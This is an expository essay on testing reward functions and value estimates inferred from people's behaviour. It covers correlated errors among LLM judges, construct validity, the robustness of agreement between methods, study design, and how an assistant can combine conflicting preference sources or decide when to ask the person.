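
Here n is the number of judges. With nine judges and ρ = .39, the result is about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

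Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained these figures from nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to models that compared answers. They tested three leading commercial models and five small open-weight models, the latter with two prompts each.

| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Equivalent number |
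|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: the same models, comparing answers | 9 | .44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |

The equivalent number describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate, however. Kohli's panel judged 72.0% of sentence pairs correctly, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at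 least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Some of the shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key. The three commercial models in Hossain and colleagues' study scored about 92%. If the key were wrong on 4% of items and the models answered all of those correctly, their apparent errors would correlate at about .48 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own, which would hide the effect.

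This problem is worse for values because there is no undisputed set of correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share, but if people supply those examples, the set can't reveal mistakes that people and models share. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes this as a limitation of every test that uses human labels as the reference. In one of its simulations, only the human annotators had a bias, and the better model agreed with them less because it did not repeat their errors.

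Models can also fail to separate traits. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models rated transcripts of school lessons. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and their scores for different aspects of teaching rose and fell together more than the experts' scores did. This resembles the halo effect in Thorndike's teacher ratings, except that here different models seem to share the same general impression.

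Some biases differ between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some models avoided labelling text as harmful while others used the label too often, so combining their labels might cancel part of the error. But every model tested on political opinions made strong positions look more neutral than they were, so a vote among those models would keep that bias.

The three-method calculation can occasionally give a warning. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how 25 language models described their own behaviour with how people and a panel of three language models rated it. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, self-descriptions correlated .53 with the panel's ratings but only .18 with people's, while the panel's and people's ratings correlated at .59. By the calculation, the trait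 would account for .53 × .59 / .18, or 174%, of the variance in the panel's ratings. A share above 100% is impossible, so the panel's ratings and the self-descriptions may share something that people's ratings lack, but with only 25 models, chance could also explain the result.

Checking the self-descriptions only against the panel would have shown a respectable correlation of .53. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found 12 papers in which researchers compared a language model's measurements with labels from other software. If nobody has validated those labels, agreement with them is little evidence of validity. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly (.99), which shows only that the model was consistent.

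### When one question means different things

Methods can also agree within every group of people and still mislead when developers compare the groups. For a questionnaire about privacy, suppose

score = a + b × concern for privacy + noise

Measurement invariance requires the questionnaire to measure the same concern in every group, with the same intercept a and slope b. If a is higher in one group, its members score higher than equally concerned people elsewhere. If b is higher, the same difference in concern produces a larger difference in scores.

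The questionnaire can also measure a different concern in each group. Suppose city householders take "privacy" to mean keeping data from companies, while village householders take it to mean keeping neighbours from looking in. Their average levels of concern, out of 7, are:

| | Concern about companies | Concern about neighbours | Answer to "How important is privacy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City householders | 5 | 3 | 5 |
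| Village householders | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Villagers report more concern for privacy but care less about data protection, so an assistant might spend more of their money on protecting data. Asking again a month later would not expose the problem, because they would give the same answers. Asking people to rank privacy among other values would not expose it either, because the ranking uses the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that consistency checks miss this failure because each person is reporting a genuine preference about something else.

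One way to detect it is to ask several specific questions and compare people from different groups who have the same total score. If city householders with a given total are more likely to refuse loyalty cards, and villagers with that total are more likely to close their curtains, the total means different things in the two groups. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. But the check compares questions with one another, so it misses anything that shifts them all equally. If politeness led villagers to answer every question one point higher, no question would stand out.

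If the groups value different things, the assistant should treat them differently, but if they read the question differently, the developers should first write a better question.

### Does agreement show that the attribute exists?

Some philosophical objections would remain even if the methods shared no error. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between methods doesn't establish either condition. Concern for privacy could make choices and rankings correlate, but so could distrust of large companies. If the householder has no view about privacy until someone asks, there may be no lasting attribute to measure, but two similar questions could still lead her to construct the same answer.

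*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that a model of differences between people doesn't show what causes changes within one person. For example, faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but each typist may make more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, a factor that explains why some householders buy more private products than others need not explain why one householder buys a private camera and then signs up for a loyalty card. To show that it does, researchers have to model what happens within that householder.

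A defender of construct validation can accept this definition of validity and still treat correlations as part of the evidence for it. Doctors likewise use patterns of symptoms to infer causes they can't observe. Cronbach and Meehl's network also lets researchers predict what should change a score, and testing those predictions gives more direct evidence about causes than a correlation does. But a defender who argues this way must accept that a good matrix is not enough on its own to establish validity.

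Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, also accept the logic of construct validation but object to how researchers apply it to well-being. Under that logic, a measure should fit everything researchers know, including philosophical accounts of what well-being is. They argue that researchers instead rely on correlations and largely avoid the philosophical question.

Correlations are a weak test of a well-being measure because almost everything people associate with well-being correlates with it. Answers to questions that ask people to judge their lives correlate more with material prosperity, while answers to questions about feelings correlate more with having friends to count on and feeling respected. Either pattern could pass as evidence of validity, so to choose between the measures, researchers would have to decide whether a good one should correlate more with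 money or with friendship.

Researchers may even use statistics to decide what a questionnaire covers. Psychologists created the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a 20-item mood questionnaire, by dropping words from a long list when a shorter list gave much the same results. The scale includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity, which seem much more important to being happy. Developers who built a privacy score from whichever behaviours correlated best could make the same mistake, keeping passwords and cookie notices but dropping whether the householder can make a phone call without her family listening.

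Alexandrova and Haybron propose an additional requirement, normative validity, which means that a measure should reflect what makes its construct important. They ask researchers to discuss this at least briefly when they validate a measure. They concede that philosophers disagree about well-being, so the discussion will not always settle which measure is best, but it could rule out a measure that has no importance under any theory of well-being. The developers of the assistant would have to state whether their estimate should reflect what the householder prefers now or what she would prefer with better information and more options. For someone with adapted preferences, the two may be opposites.

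### What independence has to mean

The philosopher William Wimsatt offers the main argument for taking agreement seriously. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if several independent methods produce it, and treats robustness as a criterion of reality. People trust that a table is real partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Wimsatt regards convergent validity as a form of robustness, and discriminant validity as a check that methods don't agree merely because they are insensitive to what they should measure.

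If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. Suppose three methods judge whether the householder cares more about privacy or saving, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, and when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.5%.

Now suppose half of each method's errors have a common cause, such as a misleading label, which makes all three methods wrong for 10% of householders. Each method is still wrong 20% of the time, but all three are now wrong for about 10% of householders, and when all three agree, they are wrong about 14% of the time. Adding more methods with the same weakness would not reduce the share of householders for whom all are wrong below 10%.

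Wimsatt calls this danger illusory robustness. His main example concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models seemed to show that group selection rarely matters. Then the biologist Michael Wade found strong effects in experiments with flour beetles and re-examined the models. Every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so differences of opinion among the researchers had not guaranteed that their models were independent.

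Using different kinds of methods doesn't guarantee that their agreement can be trusted either. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish methods that use different materials, assumptions or theories from methods that are probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind of independence, as philosophers usually understand it, is not enough. For example, a person's false belief about encryption can affect both what they buy and what they say in an interview.

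Wimsatt's argument requires the methods' errors to be independent once the true value is known. The results should still be related, since good methods respond to the same trait. But if we already knew how much the householder cares about privacy, learning that her ranking of it was too high should not make us expect her considered judgment to be too high as well. This condition fails when a wish to seem careful affects both the ranking and the judgment.

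Nobody can check this condition directly without the true value. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) suggests a more practical criterion, which is that a new method adds useful diversity if it can distinguish the favoured explanation of earlier results from a rival. For example, a purchase that nobody else will see helps test whether the householder wants to impress an interviewer. It does little to test whether she misunderstands encryption, for which a choice made after someone explains the label would be more informative.

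Two methods can be independent with respect to one error but not another, so their agreement is evidence only against explanations that would have made them disagree. If a householder has adapted to living without privacy, the most informative evidence may come from people who once lived as she does and later had a choice.

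## How would one test an inferred reward, and what should follow from each result?

To test a reward function learned from a person's behaviour, researchers would measure several of her values by several methods and compare the results with predictions written down beforehand. They would then check the reward function against decisions not used to train it. No published study appears to have done all of this for a learned reward function.

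*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It uses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how important they found seven attributes of chatbot answers, such as safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. If these statements reflect what people value, someone who says safety is very important to her should reward safe answers more when rating them.

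The link between people's priorities and their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. A priority one standard deviation higher raised an attribute's effect on the ratings by an average of only 0.09 points, which could be due to chance. When they instead scored each answer by how other participants judged the model that wrote it, the increase was 0.93 points. The figure was −0.06 when they paired each priority with judgments about a different attribute, so the link was specific to the attribute.

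Even 0.93 is small compared with the 5.56 points gained by answers one standard deviation longer, and the survey had not asked about length. Adding personal information improved predictions of which answer a person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points. The study also measured each person's priorities in only two ways, through their statements and their ratings, so it isn't a full multitrait–multimethod test.

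### Designing the study

The developers of the household assistant should first state how they intend to use the estimates. Suppose the assistant will choose products by itself as long as they cost at most 50 dollars more than the cheapest. It would need an estimate of what privacy is worth in dollars to each householder. A ranking of householders by how much they care about privacy would not be enough.

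Next, they choose at least three values and three methods. They could keep privacy, saving and the environment, and measure them by purchases that nobody else sees, a ranking of twenty values, and the householder's considered judgments of new products after she reads how each handles her data. These methods have different weaknesses. A careless shopper may rank her values carefully, and reading the facts should correct a misunderstanding that affected her purchases. The ranking and the judgments could still share an error if she wants to seem responsible, so a fourth method, such as relatives' ratings, would be worth adding.

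Two methods may also leave the same question open. A theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that combining two sources narrows the reward function when each rules out candidates that the other allows. But most sources from the same environment seem to have similar gaps. If every camera with home storage also has a better picture, for example, neither purchases nor judgments about those cameras can show which feature the householder is paying for. The developers should therefore vary the products and prices as well as the methods.

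Before collecting data, developers write down the pattern they expect. They might predict that privacy will hardly correlate with concern for the environment, that two measures of one value will correlate at least .20 higher than measures of different values, and that the prices for home storage estimated from choices and from judgments will be within 10 dollars of each other for most householders. Without a written plan, developers could report whichever figure they preferred. Chen and colleagues' plan included the test that gave 0.09. They added the comparison with judgments of the models later and label it exploratory.

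The developers then repeat each measurement on different days, with changed details so that people can't simply repeat remembered answers. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k repetitions has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the surveys of risk preference, stated attitudes had a reliability of .61 and choice tasks .25. To reach .80, the developers would need to administer a measure as reliable as the stated attitudes three times, or one as reliable as the choice tasks twelve times. This calculation assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, and repetition won't remove a bias that recurs.

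### How many people?

The standard error of a correlation, which says how far chance typically moves it, is roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

In the matrix for privacy, saving and the environment, two measures of the same value correlated at .36, while different values measured by the same method correlated at .32. With 200 householders, the standard error of the first correlation is (1 − .13) / √199, or about .06, and the standard error of the .04 difference is about .09. A sample of 200 is therefore too small to show which correlation is larger.

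The developers would need about 8,000 householders to detect that difference in four studies out of five at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only about 165 to detect the difference between .36 and .07, the correlation between scores that share neither value nor method. So a study of ordinary size can show that agreement is specific to a value, but often can't show that the value matters more than the method.

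Improving the methods would save more effort than enlarging the sample. If the developers reduced the method loading from 0.5 to 0.3 while the agreement between methods stayed at .36, the correlation within a method would fall from .32 to .16. About 330 householders would then be enough.

### Checking the estimates for individuals

The developers also need to know whether the methods agree about options. If a householder's purchases and judgments correlate at .60 across forty products, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .35 to .77. That range is too wide to certify the reward function for her alone, but the developers can look at the average and spread of such correlations across many householders.

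To compare amounts, the developers subtract one dollar figure from the other for each person. Only the purchases and judgments provide these figures, because a ranking has no prices. Suppose the price for home storage is on average 15 dollars higher in the judgments than in the purchases, and the gap has a standard deviation of 12 dollars. With 200 householders, the developers know the average gap to within about 2 dollars. But individual gaps range from about −9 to 39 dollars, so subtracting 15 dollars from everyone's stated price would still give many people the wrong price.

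Another test is to predict new decisions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received her instructions. Each then predicted her choices in 13 new pairs of lotteries. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. With just two past choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions. When participants picked which copy should choose for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

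The participants did not know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the predictions, so they had no reason to make those choices match what they had done or written earlier. The assistant's developers should copy this feature. But the new lotteries were mostly slight variations on the old ones, and scoring predictions against new choices favours predictions based on past choices, because past and new choices contain the same method effects. The developers should also hold back some considered judgments for testing, and some purchases of kinds the assistant has not seen.

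To interpret the accuracy, they also need to compare it with the accuracy of a model based on what most people buy, with no information about this householder, and with her own consistency. If she gives the same answer to 80% of repeated questions and leans equally strongly toward one answer on each, even a perfect model of her leanings would predict only about 89% of her answers.

Finally, the developers check whether the instrument works the same way across groups, for example by comparing city and village householders with the same total privacy score. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other refuse a loyalty card, the score may mean different things in the two groups. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 170 people per group, all with similar totals, so the whole sample has to be several times larger.

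### Why .5 or .7 is not a pass mark

Researchers often judge a correlation against a fixed cutoff. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, required at least .5 for agreement between measures and .8 for retests, citing earlier authors for both. These cutoffs are conventions, and no theory of measurement requires them. Noise alone can keep the correlation between two measures of the same trait below .5, as it would for stated attitudes and choice tasks in the risk surveys.

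A fixed threshold can also produce opposite verdicts on similar results. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which evaluates reward models for robots, treats .50 as the threshold for a strong correlation with human ratings. When the models compared pieces of behaviour, the new model reached .55 and an older one .49. With 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves such correlations by .02 or .03, so .49 is indistinguishable from .50. When the new model scored behaviour one piece at a time, its correlation was only .42, so whether it passed depended on the format.

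A more useful question is how often an estimate would lead to the wrong decision. The table shows how often an estimate correctly places a person above or below average, assuming that estimates and true values follow bell curves.

| Correlation between estimate and true value | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| .50 | 67% |
| .70 | 75% |
| .90 | 86% |
| .95 | 90% |

The developers never directly observe the correlation between an inferred reward and the true value. If two equally good methods have unrelated errors and correlate at .50 with each other, each correlates with the true value at the square root of .50, or about .71. If the methods share an error, their correlation with the true value is usually lower.

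How often an estimate has to be right depends on the stakes. If acting on a correct estimate gains the householder G dollars and acting on a wrong one loses her L dollars, the assistant should act only if the chance of being right exceeds

L / (G + L)

The wrong dish soap might lose her as much as the right one gains her, so the assistant only needs to be more than 50% sure of its choice. Before choosing a monitoring contract that would gain her 20 dollars if she wants it and lose her 180 if she doesn't, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure that she wants it.

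The same estimate can meet this standard for one householder and fail it for another. With a correlation of .70, the assistant can be about 97% sure that someone who scores two standard deviations above average is above average, but it can barely tell which side of the average someone with a score close to it is on. The developers could let the assistant act for people whose scores are far from average and have it ask everyone else.

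### What to do with each result

| Result | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Methods agree about each value, and different values stay separate | The scores reflect the values, unless the methods share an error | Use the estimates for the stated purpose and keep checking them against new decisions |
| Methods agree, but the scores for different values are hard to tell apart | The scores reflect something general, such as distrust of companies or a habit of giving high ratings | Don't trade one value off against another; add values that should be unrelated and a more different method |
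| Each method gives repeatable results, but the methods disagree | A method is biased, the methods measure different things, or people construct a different answer for each | Keep the estimates apart; act where they recommend the same thing, and otherwise investigate or ask |
| A method gives different results each time | The measurement is noisy, or the person has no settled preference | Repeat and average; if the answers still vary, choose options the person can reverse |
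| Methods agree on ranks but not on amounts | The order of priorities may be right, but at least one set of prices is wrong | Choose between products that cost the same; ask before spending more |

One study can give several of these results. The privacy scores might pass while the environment scores are mostly noise, in which case the assistant could choose a camera but should ask about solar panels. The right response to a result also depends on the intended use. A mismatch in amounts would rule out letting the assistant spend up to 50 dollars without asking, but it would matter much less if the assistant only decided which products to list first.

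### When two sources conflict

The hardest case is when reliable methods disagree, because collecting more of the same data won't resolve the conflict. If a developer uses a language model to resolve it, the result depends on the model. Ellis and Huang found that when a person's choices and her written instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did. A developer who switched models could therefore change which source prevails without meaning to.

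Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, propose keeping a broad set of candidate reward functions until there is more information. In one of their examples, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources, as Bayes' rule does for independent evidence, works badly here because each candidate reward is very unlikely according to at least one source, so the result depends on small differences between very low probabilities. Baur and colleagues combine feedback this way, but all the feedback in their tests came from one true reward.

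Another of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' examples shows what a broad set looks like. An assistant has to book Alice a flight and scores each one as

reward = −(cost weight × dollars) − (time weight × hours)

Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a cost weight of 1 and a time weight of 9. Her past bookings suggest the reverse. Suppose the assistant considers every mixture of these two rewards equally likely. The share of the total weight that falls on time then ranges from 10% to 90%, and it determines which flight is best:

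| Share of weight on time | Best flight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1 dollar, 9 hours | 13% |
| 20 to 57% | 2 dollars, 5 hours | 46% |
| 57 to 75% | 6 dollars, 2 hours | 22% |
| Above 75% | 9 dollars, 1 hour | 19% |

An assistant that averaged the two sources would give cost and time a weight of 5 each and book the 2-dollar flight. That flight isn't the best choice under either source's weights, and the average doesn't show any uncertainty. With the broad set, the assistant can see that its best guess is probably wrong, so it has a reason to check with Alice before booking.

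Averaging two sources can discard a feature that the assistant would choose by following either one alone. Suppose one source scores cameras only on picture quality and the other only on low price. One camera scores 1 on quality and 0 on price, another scores 0 on quality and 1 on price, and both happen to store video at home. A third camera scores 0.8 on both but sends its video to the maker. An assistant that averages the scores would buy the third camera, because its average of 0.8 beats the others' 0.5.

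### How a broad set makes a system cautious

To make use of the uncertainty, Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalise actions that rule out things the person may turn out to want:

score of an action = expected reward − λ × expected loss of attainable reward

For each candidate reward function, the loss is how much less the agent could achieve after taking the action than after doing nothing. λ is the weight given to keeping options open.

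They tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast, but can't undo any step. One source rewarded only cake and the other only toast. Suppose the agent has already made dough, thinks each source is equally likely to be right, and would get a reward of 1 for the right dish. Making toast has an expected reward of 0.5. But if Alice wants cake, making toast destroys a reward of 1, so the expected loss is 0.5 and, with λ = 1, the score is 0. Waiting loses almost no reward and leaves both dishes possible. The agent therefore makes dough, which both dishes need, and then stops. An agent that added the two rewards together made toast, because the toast reward was larger.

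The main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the set of candidate rewards from simulated behaviour. It picks a random proportion, say 70%, and simulates an agent that pursues the first reward in about that share of its runs and the second in the rest. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a single reward function that explains all the runs. Repeating this with other proportions produces the set. If the simulated agents are all equally noisy, following any reward in the set is, on average, at least as good for the person as following the worse of the two sources.

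A variant called MIRD-IF allows each source to be wrong about different features. It considers every way of taking each feature's weight from one source or the other, so ten disputed features give 1,024 combinations. In another kitchen test, both sources also gave a small reward to pasta, which needs flour but not dough. MIRD made dough, which ruled out pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, in case the first source was wrong about cake and the second about toast. A more cautious method protects the person against more kinds of error but gets less done.

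Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in this kitchen, where the agent knew exactly what each action would do. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent sometimes did nothing when making dough would have been better. A broad set of candidate rewards also gives no protection when both sources contain the same mistake. If the householder's purchases and judgments both rest on the belief that "encrypted" means private, most or all of the candidates will favor the wrong camera.

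More recent proposals have similar limits. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an agent that becomes more cautious when annotators disagree about a reward or when its own estimates differ. The method assumes that disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be. That assumption fails when everyone makes the same error.

*LEMUR* (2026) avoids combining the sources by learning a separate reward model for each of two simulated teachers. In one robot simulation, agents achieved over 90% of what they could have with the true rewards, even when the teachers' priorities differed widely. This works for two householders who want different things on different occasions. If one householder's purchases and judgments conflict, separate models show the conflict, but the assistant still has to decide which camera to buy.

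### Asking the person

The assistant could ask her, but constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose asking only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose home storage adds 27 dollars to the camera's price and is equally likely to be worth 20 or 35 dollars to the householder. If the assistant buys the camera without asking, she either gains 8 dollars or loses 7, for an average gain of 0.50. If it asks first, it buys only when she would gain 8 dollars, for an average gain of 4. Her answer is therefore worth 3.50 dollars, so asking is worthwhile if it takes a dollar's worth of her time. But suppose she can return the camera for 1 dollar. Buying it and letting her decide whether to keep it is then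 worth 3.50 on average, while asking first is worth 3 after subtracting the value of her time, so the assistant should buy it without asking.

In a simulated household-planning test, the method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, the users were language models that the researchers had told what to prefer. A real householder's answer is another self-report, so if the assistant asks again what she would pay and she says 35 dollars, it has only repeated one of the two methods that disagree.

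It is more useful to ask why the conflict arose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that looks for features a person's demonstrations left unclear, then requests new demonstrations that focus on those features. This helps distinguish indifference from a preference the person had no chance to show. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which comparisons to show people, and tells them what to attend to. Its method learned the reward faster than a standard method in simulations and in a user study, though only for simple tabletop tasks, and a wrong diagnosis leads it to ask the wrong questions.

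The assistant could do something similar with the two cameras. It could explain who can watch the videos, offer the householder both models with the private one priced 27 dollars higher, and let her actually buy one, with the option to return it. If she buys the private model and keeps it, 20 dollars was probably too low. If she chooses the other one, her stated price of 35 dollars was probably too high.
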